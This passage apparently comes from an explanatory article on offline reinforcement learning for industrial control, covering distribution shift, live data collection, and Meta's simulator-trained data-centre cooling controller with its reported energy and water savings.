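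There is less evidence from industrial processes. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) trained controllers on data from a polymer process run by conventional controllers, then used a learned cost model to adjust the trained controllers' commands during operation. The adjustments improved both a policy that copied the logged actions and one trained with implicit Q-learning during a change of product grade. The method is promising for correcting commands while a plant is running, but the experiment did not test it in conditions outside the logs.

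Mowgli, the video-call controller trained with CQL, is a more relevant case. It performed poorly on types of network missing from its logs. A controller's actions do not determine which network it runs on, so this change in conditions was imposed from outside, and CQL's penalty did not protect against it. By contrast, the controllers that Wang and colleagues trained on American weather could run a simulated data centre in Hong Kong's climate, perhaps because the two climates overlap enough for interpolation.

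### Simulating the missing conditions

The most direct remedy for a condition missing from the logs is to collect data on it. Chen and colleagues found that adding exploratory data or a little live practice reduced the losses of their offline programs. In one experiment, live steps amounting to 6% of the dataset restored the online program's performance. A plant could try slightly different fan speeds this way, but no operator would shut off the water supply of a working server room to collect data.

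Meta instead uses a simulator to train its controller on conditions its data centres have not yet experienced, along with historical records. The data centres cool their servers with outdoor air, adding water when the air is too hot or too dry, and the controller sets how much air the supply fans deliver. From each starting state, the program tries different airflows, and the simulator calculates the next state and the reward. The policy then learns from the actions with the best rewards.

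The simulator is a physical model of the building. Engineers enter the building's geometry, materials, equipment and control rules, and the simulator solves differential equations to calculate temperatures, pressures and energy use. Such a model can extrapolate better than a network fitted to logs because conservation of energy holds even at temperatures nobody has recorded.

An engineer could simulate the server room's pump failure and try every fan speed. If the rewards are −6 at 70%, −4 at 80% and −1 at 100%, the policy learns to run the fans at full speed. Uniformly lowering its old values would not have produced this behavior. If the policy overestimates a command's value, the next simulated trial corrects the mistake, much as trial and error does on a real plant.

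The remaining errors come from the simulator. Equipment may behave differently in extreme heat, for instance because servers slow down to avoid overheating, and calibrating the simulator against ordinary records would not reveal this. Engineers also have to anticipate each condition, including combinations such as a pump failure during a heat wave. And many plants lack a good simulator.

Meta began a pilot in one data-centre region in 2021. It reports that the controller cut the supply fans' energy use by an average of 20% and water use by 4%, while temperatures stayed within their limits. If fan power varies with the cube of speed, the energy saving corresponds to only about 7% less airflow. Meta also says that training on simulated scenarios makes the controller more reliable during unusual events. This is plausible, but its published results include no such event and no comparison with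 a controller trained only on the logs.

An operator who trains a controller only from logs can still test it in a simulator. Starting the controller in a simulated pump failure would show whether it keeps the fan at 70%.
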